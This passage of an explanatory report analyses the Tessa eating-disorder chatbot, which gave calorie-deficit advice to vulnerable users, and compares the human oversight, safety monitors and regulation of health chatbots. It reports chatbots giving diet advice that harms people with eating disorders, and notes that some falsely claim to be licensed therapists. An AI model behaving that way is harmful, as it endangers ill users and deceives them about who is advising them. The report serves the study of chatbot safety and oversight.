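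Tessa had about 5,000 users in its first 15 months, or about 11 a day. NEDA has not said how many messages they sent. If they wrote as much as the users in the transcript study, who averaged about 22 comments each, Tessa received around 240 messages a day. Over the Memorial Day weekend it received 28,000, or more than 9,000 a day if the weekend lasted three days. That would be nearly 40 times the usual traffic, far more than the 600% increase Rauws reported, so probably either he was comparing the weekend with a busier period or the earlier users wrote more than this estimate assumes. Either way, Tessa received far more questions than usual that weekend, and many were about losing weight.

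### What an error rate of 0.1% means

Even at Rauws's figure of 0.1%, checking a modest number of replies would probably have revealed the problem. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance that n replies are all acceptable is 0.999^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad reply is 1 - 0.999^n. That is about 10% for 100 replies, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

At the estimated 240 messages a day, Tessa would have sent 3,000 replies in less than two weeks. The researchers had read at least 2,000 lines an hour, and at that rate 3,000 replies would take an hour and a half. They were skimming a script they knew, at less than two seconds a line, and new text would take longer. But even at ten seconds a reply, one person could have read all 3,000 in little more than a working day.

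If Rauws's 0.1% rate applied to all of Tessa's replies, the weekend's 28,000 messages would have received about 28 bad replies. He may have meant only answers from the generative feature, in which case there would have been fewer if the script still produced most replies. If Cass counted only the failures that people reported, there could have been many more.

The example also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. Maxwell and Conason both asked about weight, and both got advice about a calorie deficit. Suppose 1% of messages ask how to lose weight, and Tessa answers a tenth of those badly and everything else well. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, but a person who asks about losing weight has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. Someone checking transcripts at random would still need to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, while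 a tester who asked only about losing weight would need 29 questions for the same chance. A charity with little money would have done better to test the most dangerous questions first.

### Were the testers' questions unfair?

Tessa's defenders say people judged it by the wrong standard. Fitzsimmons-Craft told The New York Times that it was "a totally different service" from the helpline, and that her team had shown it was effective as prevention for people at high risk. A course on body image isn't expected to do a counselor's work. The weekend's testers also asked many questions about weight loss and healthy eating, which made them unlike typical users, so a failure rate measured that weekend would probably overstate how often Tessa gave bad advice in an ordinary week.

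But the questions were ordinary. Healthy eating was one of the course's topics, and a user in Chan and colleagues' transcripts had asked whether to eat when hungry or to have "3 meals a day and two snacks". Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale. People who worry about their weight will ask an eating-disorder charity's chatbot about food and weight, whatever its designers meant it for. Kandel told The New York Times that if someone who is ill asks for help and gets content that triggers the illness, it "can do so much more harm than good". Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, said in KFF Health News that people sometimes find it hard to ignore a chatbot's bad advice, especially in a crisis.

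The critics are right that such users needed a way to reach a person. Tessa's only route was a crisis module that could refer people to a hotline, and it was triggered nine times during the transcript study. But it was designed to detect signs of suicide or self-harm, so someone who calmly wrote that she had an eating disorder and wanted to lose weight would not necessarily have triggered it. The researchers had referred the volunteers they screened out to NEDA's helpline, where they could reach a person, but NEDA later decided to close it.

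Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, tested Tessa, the proposed replacement, after NEDA announced the helpline's closure. She asked it some of the questions she heard most often from the helpline's users, and it gave her unrelated links. She told KFF Health News that she feared people would leave the site feeling that nobody was there for them. Her test shows that Tessa could fail the helpline's users even when it gave no diet advice.

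### How later chatbots handled oversight

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, has had much closer supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author of its trial, had also worked on Tessa. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder; 106 received the chatbot and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, concerns about weight and body image had fallen by an average of 19% among Therabot users at high risk of an eating disorder, significantly more than in the control group.

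Dartmouth describes these participants in one place as diagnosed with an eating disorder and in another as at risk of one. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* states that they were at high risk but had no established disorder. So this trial, like Tessa's, is evidence about prevention, not treatment.

The researchers checked Therabot's conversations throughout. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. About 95% of the Therabot group used it, sending an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. Tessa received close to that number in one weekend. If Therabot sent one reply to each message, staff corrected about 0.05% of its replies. Rauws's figure for Tessa was only twice as high. The two rates are not strictly comparable,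 but they suggest that Therabot's users were better protected mainly because staff were ready to correct its mistakes, and less because it made few. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

Such supervision is still unusual. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that human oversight was limited and that few studies tracked harm systematically. Cost may be one reason, but it need not be prohibitive. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and did not need to telephone anyone. At that rate, a clinician would have had to check on about 400 of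 Tessa's 5,000 users in 15 months, or less than one a day. NEDA's visitors would probably have needed more attention, because the pilot excluded people at higher risk, including those with suicidal thoughts.

Nobody monitors JEM, an eating-disorder chatbot in Australia and Canada, but it can only send replies that people have written in advance. Its website tells users that no human is watching and whom to contact in an emergency, and a button offers urgent help at any time. When JEM does not understand a message, it replies that it did not understand and gives contact details for crisis services, whereas Tessa's stock reply in the same situation was that it had no answer yet. From late 2022, Tessa had neither JEM's restriction to prewritten replies nor, as far as anyone has shown, Therabot's supervision.

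*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) covers JEM's first six months in each country, during which people opened it about 8,200 times. The developers had launched it without a randomized trial because demand for support was so high during the pandemic. Of the 230 users who completed the main survey, 57% said they had come because they thought they might have an eating disorder. This supports Tessa's critics, since it suggests that a public chatbot about eating disorders attracts many people who may already be ill. About two-thirds of respondents intended to seek further support.

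Users reported no harm from JEM during the study, but the researchers did not assess every aspect of its safety. They also received only about one completed survey for every 36 sessions. An absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety in any case. Tessa had been on NEDA's website for about eight months before the earliest publicly known complaint, Ostroff's screenshots.

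## Do health chatbots need regulation?

To prevent Tessa's calorie advice, a rule would have had to cover free prevention courses and changes made after launch. Medical-device law comes closest to such a rule, but NEDA might have avoided it by describing Tessa as a wellness product. Far more people now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT about their health, and those chatbots mostly fall outside the rules for health products.

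### The case for approval before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes what the speakers wanted.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that companies should have to test health chatbots in randomized trials. She opposed the FDA's easier 510(k) route, which requires a company to show only that its product is equivalent to one already on the market. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to show before release how a tool's behavior might change over time. He warned that the FDA too often approves products first and investigates problems later.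 Their case is strong where users cannot judge the advice themselves, as with the patients in Choi and colleagues' study who never questioned a chatbot's bad replies.

Zuckerman also said that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency as understaffed as the FDA. This is a reason not to rely on approval alone. Tessa does not appear in the FDA's summary, although one of the speakers, Nicholas Jacobson, had worked on the chatbot.

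### Would Tessa have been a medical device?

US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose. The definition, which the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces, includes products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It makes no exception for free products or charities. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) likewise counts products meant to prevent a psychiatric condition as mental health devices. The researchers built Tessa to prevent eating disorders, so on a plain reading it was a device.

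In 2016 Congress exempted software from the FDA's medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to preventing or treating a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce those rules against other low-risk "general wellness" products. The current version of this policy dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2019 version, which was in force when NEDA launched Tessa.

Under the current policy, whether a chatbot counts as a wellness product depends heavily on what its provider claims. A product that claims to treat anorexia does not count, but one that claims to boost self-esteem, encourage healthy eating or help with weight loss can. The FDA gives no example of a claim to prevent an eating disorder, but it accepts claims that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" certain chronic diseases, such as heart disease and type 2 diabetes, if experts generally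 agree on the link. NEDA had advertised Tessa as "a wellness chatbot", so it could have argued that Tessa was exempt, though the researchers' published trial of Tessa as a prevention program would have weakened that argument.

The wellness policy covers only low-risk products, but the FDA's test for risk suits physical devices better than chatbots. The FDA considers whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that could be dangerous without specific controls. A generative chatbot for people with eating disorders arguably needs such controls. But one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device is a weight-management app that records what people eat and alerts them to "unhealthy dietary activity". The policy makes no separate provision for people with eating disorders, whom such an app could harm.

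Zuckerman's criticism of the policy fits Tessa well. She told the committee that wellness tools and mental health devices overlap, and that vulnerable users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis.

### What device rules would have done about the upgrade

If the FDA had authorized the scripted Tessa, Cass could not have added generative AI without considering whether it needed a new authorization. Manufacturers generally need one for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its first application to describe future changes and how it will test them. A plan for a scripted course would probably not have covered AI-generated answers. Cass would have had to follow these rules even if its contract with NEDA allowed the change.

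This is the best argument for treating Tessa as a device, but it assumes that Cass would have recognized its upgrade as a significant change and reported it. Rauws described the change as part of a systems upgrade. If Cass had not reported it, the FDA might have learned of it only from complaints or an inspection.

Requiring approval might also have kept the scripted course off NEDA's website. The FDA's advisers wanted trials of generative therapy to use a tougher comparison than a waiting list, the only comparison in Tessa's trial. However, they were discussing a riskier product, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, so the FDA might have required less evidence for a prevention course.

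The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI. When its advisers met, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from the app company veisund, reports that there were still none among the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August, which Moen overlooks in saying that the agency had done nothing in public since the meeting.

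According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to rate devices on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how serious a wrong answer would be. After the upgrade, Tessa would have rated high for independence because it answered users directly. Its rating for seriousness would have depended on whether the FDA judged the risk to healthy adults or to people with eating disorders.

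In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. Some legal experts question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A discussion paper is not binding, so the existing device rules still apply.

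### State laws that restrict AI therapy

Some states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) gives Illinois as an example. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or counsel clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

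The main argument for such a law is accountability, because a chatbot can't lose a license for harming a patient the way a therapist can. Chase Chick, who runs the company Gray Sky AI, told the FDA's advisers that a licensed clinician should oversee any AI product that gives health support, and that companies should have to employ enough clinicians for their number of users. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study how people use chatbots for mental health support, said at the same meeting that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

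Illinois's law would probably not have covered Tessa, because it exempts public self-help and educational materials that do not claim to be therapy. The researchers had written a course on body image and never presented it as treatment. By May 2023, NEDA would have had more trouble claiming the exemption, because Tessa's introduction described it as a chatbot for people "struggling with eating disorders". Even then, a court would have had to decide whether Tessa was therapy, not whether anyone had tested the upgrade.

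California's Senate Bill 243 would have helped even less. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) calls it the first US law to set safeguards for AI chatbots. The bill covers companion chatbots, and its main safety requirement concerns suicide and self-harm. Tessa already had a crisis module for those, but it did not stop the diet advice.

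### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Olisaeloka and colleagues count healthcare AI among these, but not every health chatbot qualifies. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Device law covers products for preventing disease, so Tessa might have counted as high-risk, depending on its risk class under that law.

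In that case, a substantial change that the original assessment had not foreseen would have required a new assessment. NEDA would also have had duties, because the Act requires organizations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. The FDA's device rules, by contrast, mainly bind manufacturers. Duties for the organizations that use a system suit the Tessa case, since NEDA apparently did not know how its own chatbot worked. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the FDA's advisers that deployers, not developers, usually bear the liability for health AI.

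These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027 for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

### Independent testing and voluntary standards

Celi and Hilel, two speakers from MIT, told the FDA's advisers that a one-time review cannot keep up with constantly updated tools. They want the FDA to make companies provide a testing interface so independent researchers, clinicians and patients can try out a chatbot with simulated users. This would have worked well for Tessa because it would not have depended on Cass announcing the upgrade. Conason had confirmed the calorie advice with a simple test of this kind.

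But testers have to think of the right questions. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) presents an independent monitor that reads conversations with therapy chatbots and flags eight kinds of risk. On 100 conversations written by clinicians, it agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time for every kind. None of the eight is about food or dieting. The closest is a catch-all for rude, repetitive or "otherwise inappropriate" remarks by the chatbot, of which the monitor caught only 68%. It could easily have missed Tessa's polite calorie advice.

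Other proposals rely on companies to test their own products. Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025) work for Unmind, which sells a mental health chatbot. In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, they argue that companies should show that their chatbots meet shared criteria for safety and evidence even where the law does not require it. They also want patients to help write the criteria and rate conversations, because professionals posing as patients will not think of everything a real user might say. They do not mention Tessa, but Reddy and Reddy do, and they also recommend controls from voluntary standards.

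To catch Tessa's calorie advice, which was conventional for healthy adults, the criteria would have had to mention eating disorders specifically.

The 2026 review by Olisaeloka and colleagues indicates what developers do when standards are voluntary. It covers 21 studies from 11 countries. Developers had trained the model further on selected material in 12 studies and had used written instructions to control it in nine. The review describes some form of continuing human oversight for seven chatbots, ranging from clinicians who supervised every reply to researchers who only kept in touch with participants. Only two studies had a formal process for recording harmful events, and none defined what counted as one. Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which protected those people but meant that the chatbots weren't tested with them.

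One of the chatbots in the review, a generative version of Woebot, shows why testing before release is not enough. Its developers tried it with up to 42 invented users and found no violations of their rules, which banned clinical advice, diagnoses and offensive language. In the trial that followed, they found four cases of undesired behavior through monitoring, including a message that endorsed being hungover. None of the four caused serious harm.

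Most of the 21 studies were early tests, and few involved commercial products, so companies may take precautions that the review missed. Olisaeloka and colleagues want regulators to treat therapeutic chatbots as high-risk and require continuous monitoring. They doubt that staff could read every conversation in a large service, so they suggest using software to flag the riskiest ones for people to read.

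### The worry about access

Michigan Public reported that Tessa's removal set off a debate about using AI to make up for a severe shortage of clinicians. Parks and colleagues warn that withholding digital tools may be riskier than offering them, and quote a patient whose alternative to AI therapy was "to receive nothing". Jacobson, who went on to develop Therabot, argued against rigid rules that would tie chatbots to a single diagnosis or make them prescription-only. He wanted developers to test their chatbots continuously and the FDA to audit how they do it. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said existing rules already cover the main risks of such products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

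Most of these people develop chatbots or represent companies that do, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their concern is reasonable. Few people with an eating disorder get formal help, and a free course that modestly reduces the risk of developing one is worth having. An expensive approval process could easily have been unaffordable for a charity that paid nothing for its chatbot.

The argument supports the scripted Tessa much better than the upgraded one, because nobody had shown that the generative feature helped anyone. It also depends on a chatbot adding to the help available, but NEDA was closing its helpline, and the chatbot was going to replace human support.

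### General-purpose chatbots

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine. The editorial notes that companies usually have to treat purpose-built health tools as medical devices, but that general-purpose tools fall outside the traditional rules. The FDA's advisers did not consider general-purpose tools at their meeting either. Their chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools.

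Other chatbots can make the same mistake as Tessa. In Gulf News' *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*, Fitzsimmons-Craft pointed out that people can be very open with a chatbot, which is good if it can help them and bad if it can't. The article cited Tessa as an example of what can go wrong. NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, December 2026) reported that diet advice from chatbots could make eating disorders worse.

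*How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant with questions from ten fictional children aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, some were worried, and two showed signs of an eating disorder. Each chatbot received each child's questions once. The chatbots discouraged crash diets and, in all 20 conversations, recommended talking to an adult or a professional. But they also suggested drinking water to avoid snacking and sometimes listed commercial diets after the child had given their age. They did not ask follow-up questions or direct anyone to a recognized service such as Britain's National Health Service. The conversations took place between December 2023 and January 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

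Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested newer models in longer conversations. They generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases in which chatbots had reportedly contributed to serious harm. Three of the cases involved anorexia. In each scenario, a simulated user gradually became more ill. In the anorexia scenarios, 90.0% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 81.0% for Google's Gemma 3 and 61.8% for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because it also wrote the simulated users' messages and a smaller version of it graded the replies.

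Across all the conditions in the study, which also included depression and psychosis, GPT-5 did worst at the earliest stage of illness, improving matters 76.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% at the fourth stage. If this holds for eating disorders, GPT-5 is least helpful at the stage when a prevention program like Tessa is supposed to help.

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether models become more careful when they know more about the user. They put each of 97 forum questions to three models 17 times, once alone and 16 times with a short invented profile. Another model, Claude, graded each answer for seven kinds of harm, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the percentage of the 14 possible points that an answer earned.

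| Difference between users | Difference in safety score |
|---|---|
| Says they have an eating disorder, or doesn't | 10 to 14 points safer if they say so |
| Low or high body mass index (BMI) | About 15 points safer for low BMI in two models, 25 in the third |
| Woman or man | Generally under 5 points, safer for women |
| White, or Black or Asian | Generally under 5 points, safer for White users |

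BMI is weight relative to height. A 15-point gap is about two of the 14 points, the difference between low and high risk for one kind of harm. The profiles also gave a target BMI, which may have made the models more cautious. Some extra caution with very thin users is justified because they may be in immediate physical danger. But most people with eating disorders are not underweight, as Conason pointed out, so many would get the less careful answers.

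The models probably did somewhat worse than these scores suggest, because Claude graded more leniently than a clinician who checked a sample. The two gave the same grade in 74% of cases, but Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% and higher in 7%. With only one clinician, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was personal judgment.

None of these experiments shows what people do with the advice. Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, made this point about a different study of AI diet plans in Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*. She said the teenagers she works with know that chatbots have limits and often check other sources.

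Making chatbots refuse every question about food is not a good solution. The clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), another test of language models on eating-disorder questions, wanted answers that balance safety with empathy. Sheen and colleagues warn that teenagers who get a refusal may turn to eating-disorder forums instead.

Stricter rules that applied only to dedicated health chatbots could make matters worse if they led charities to withdraw a tested course and its users turned to ChatGPT. Regulators could avoid this by requiring any widely used chatbot, whatever its stated purpose, to pass regular tests with questions from people who have eating disorders. This requirement would have covered Tessa before and after the upgrade if it also applied to small services. Neither the FDA's device rules nor Illinois's law requires such tests.
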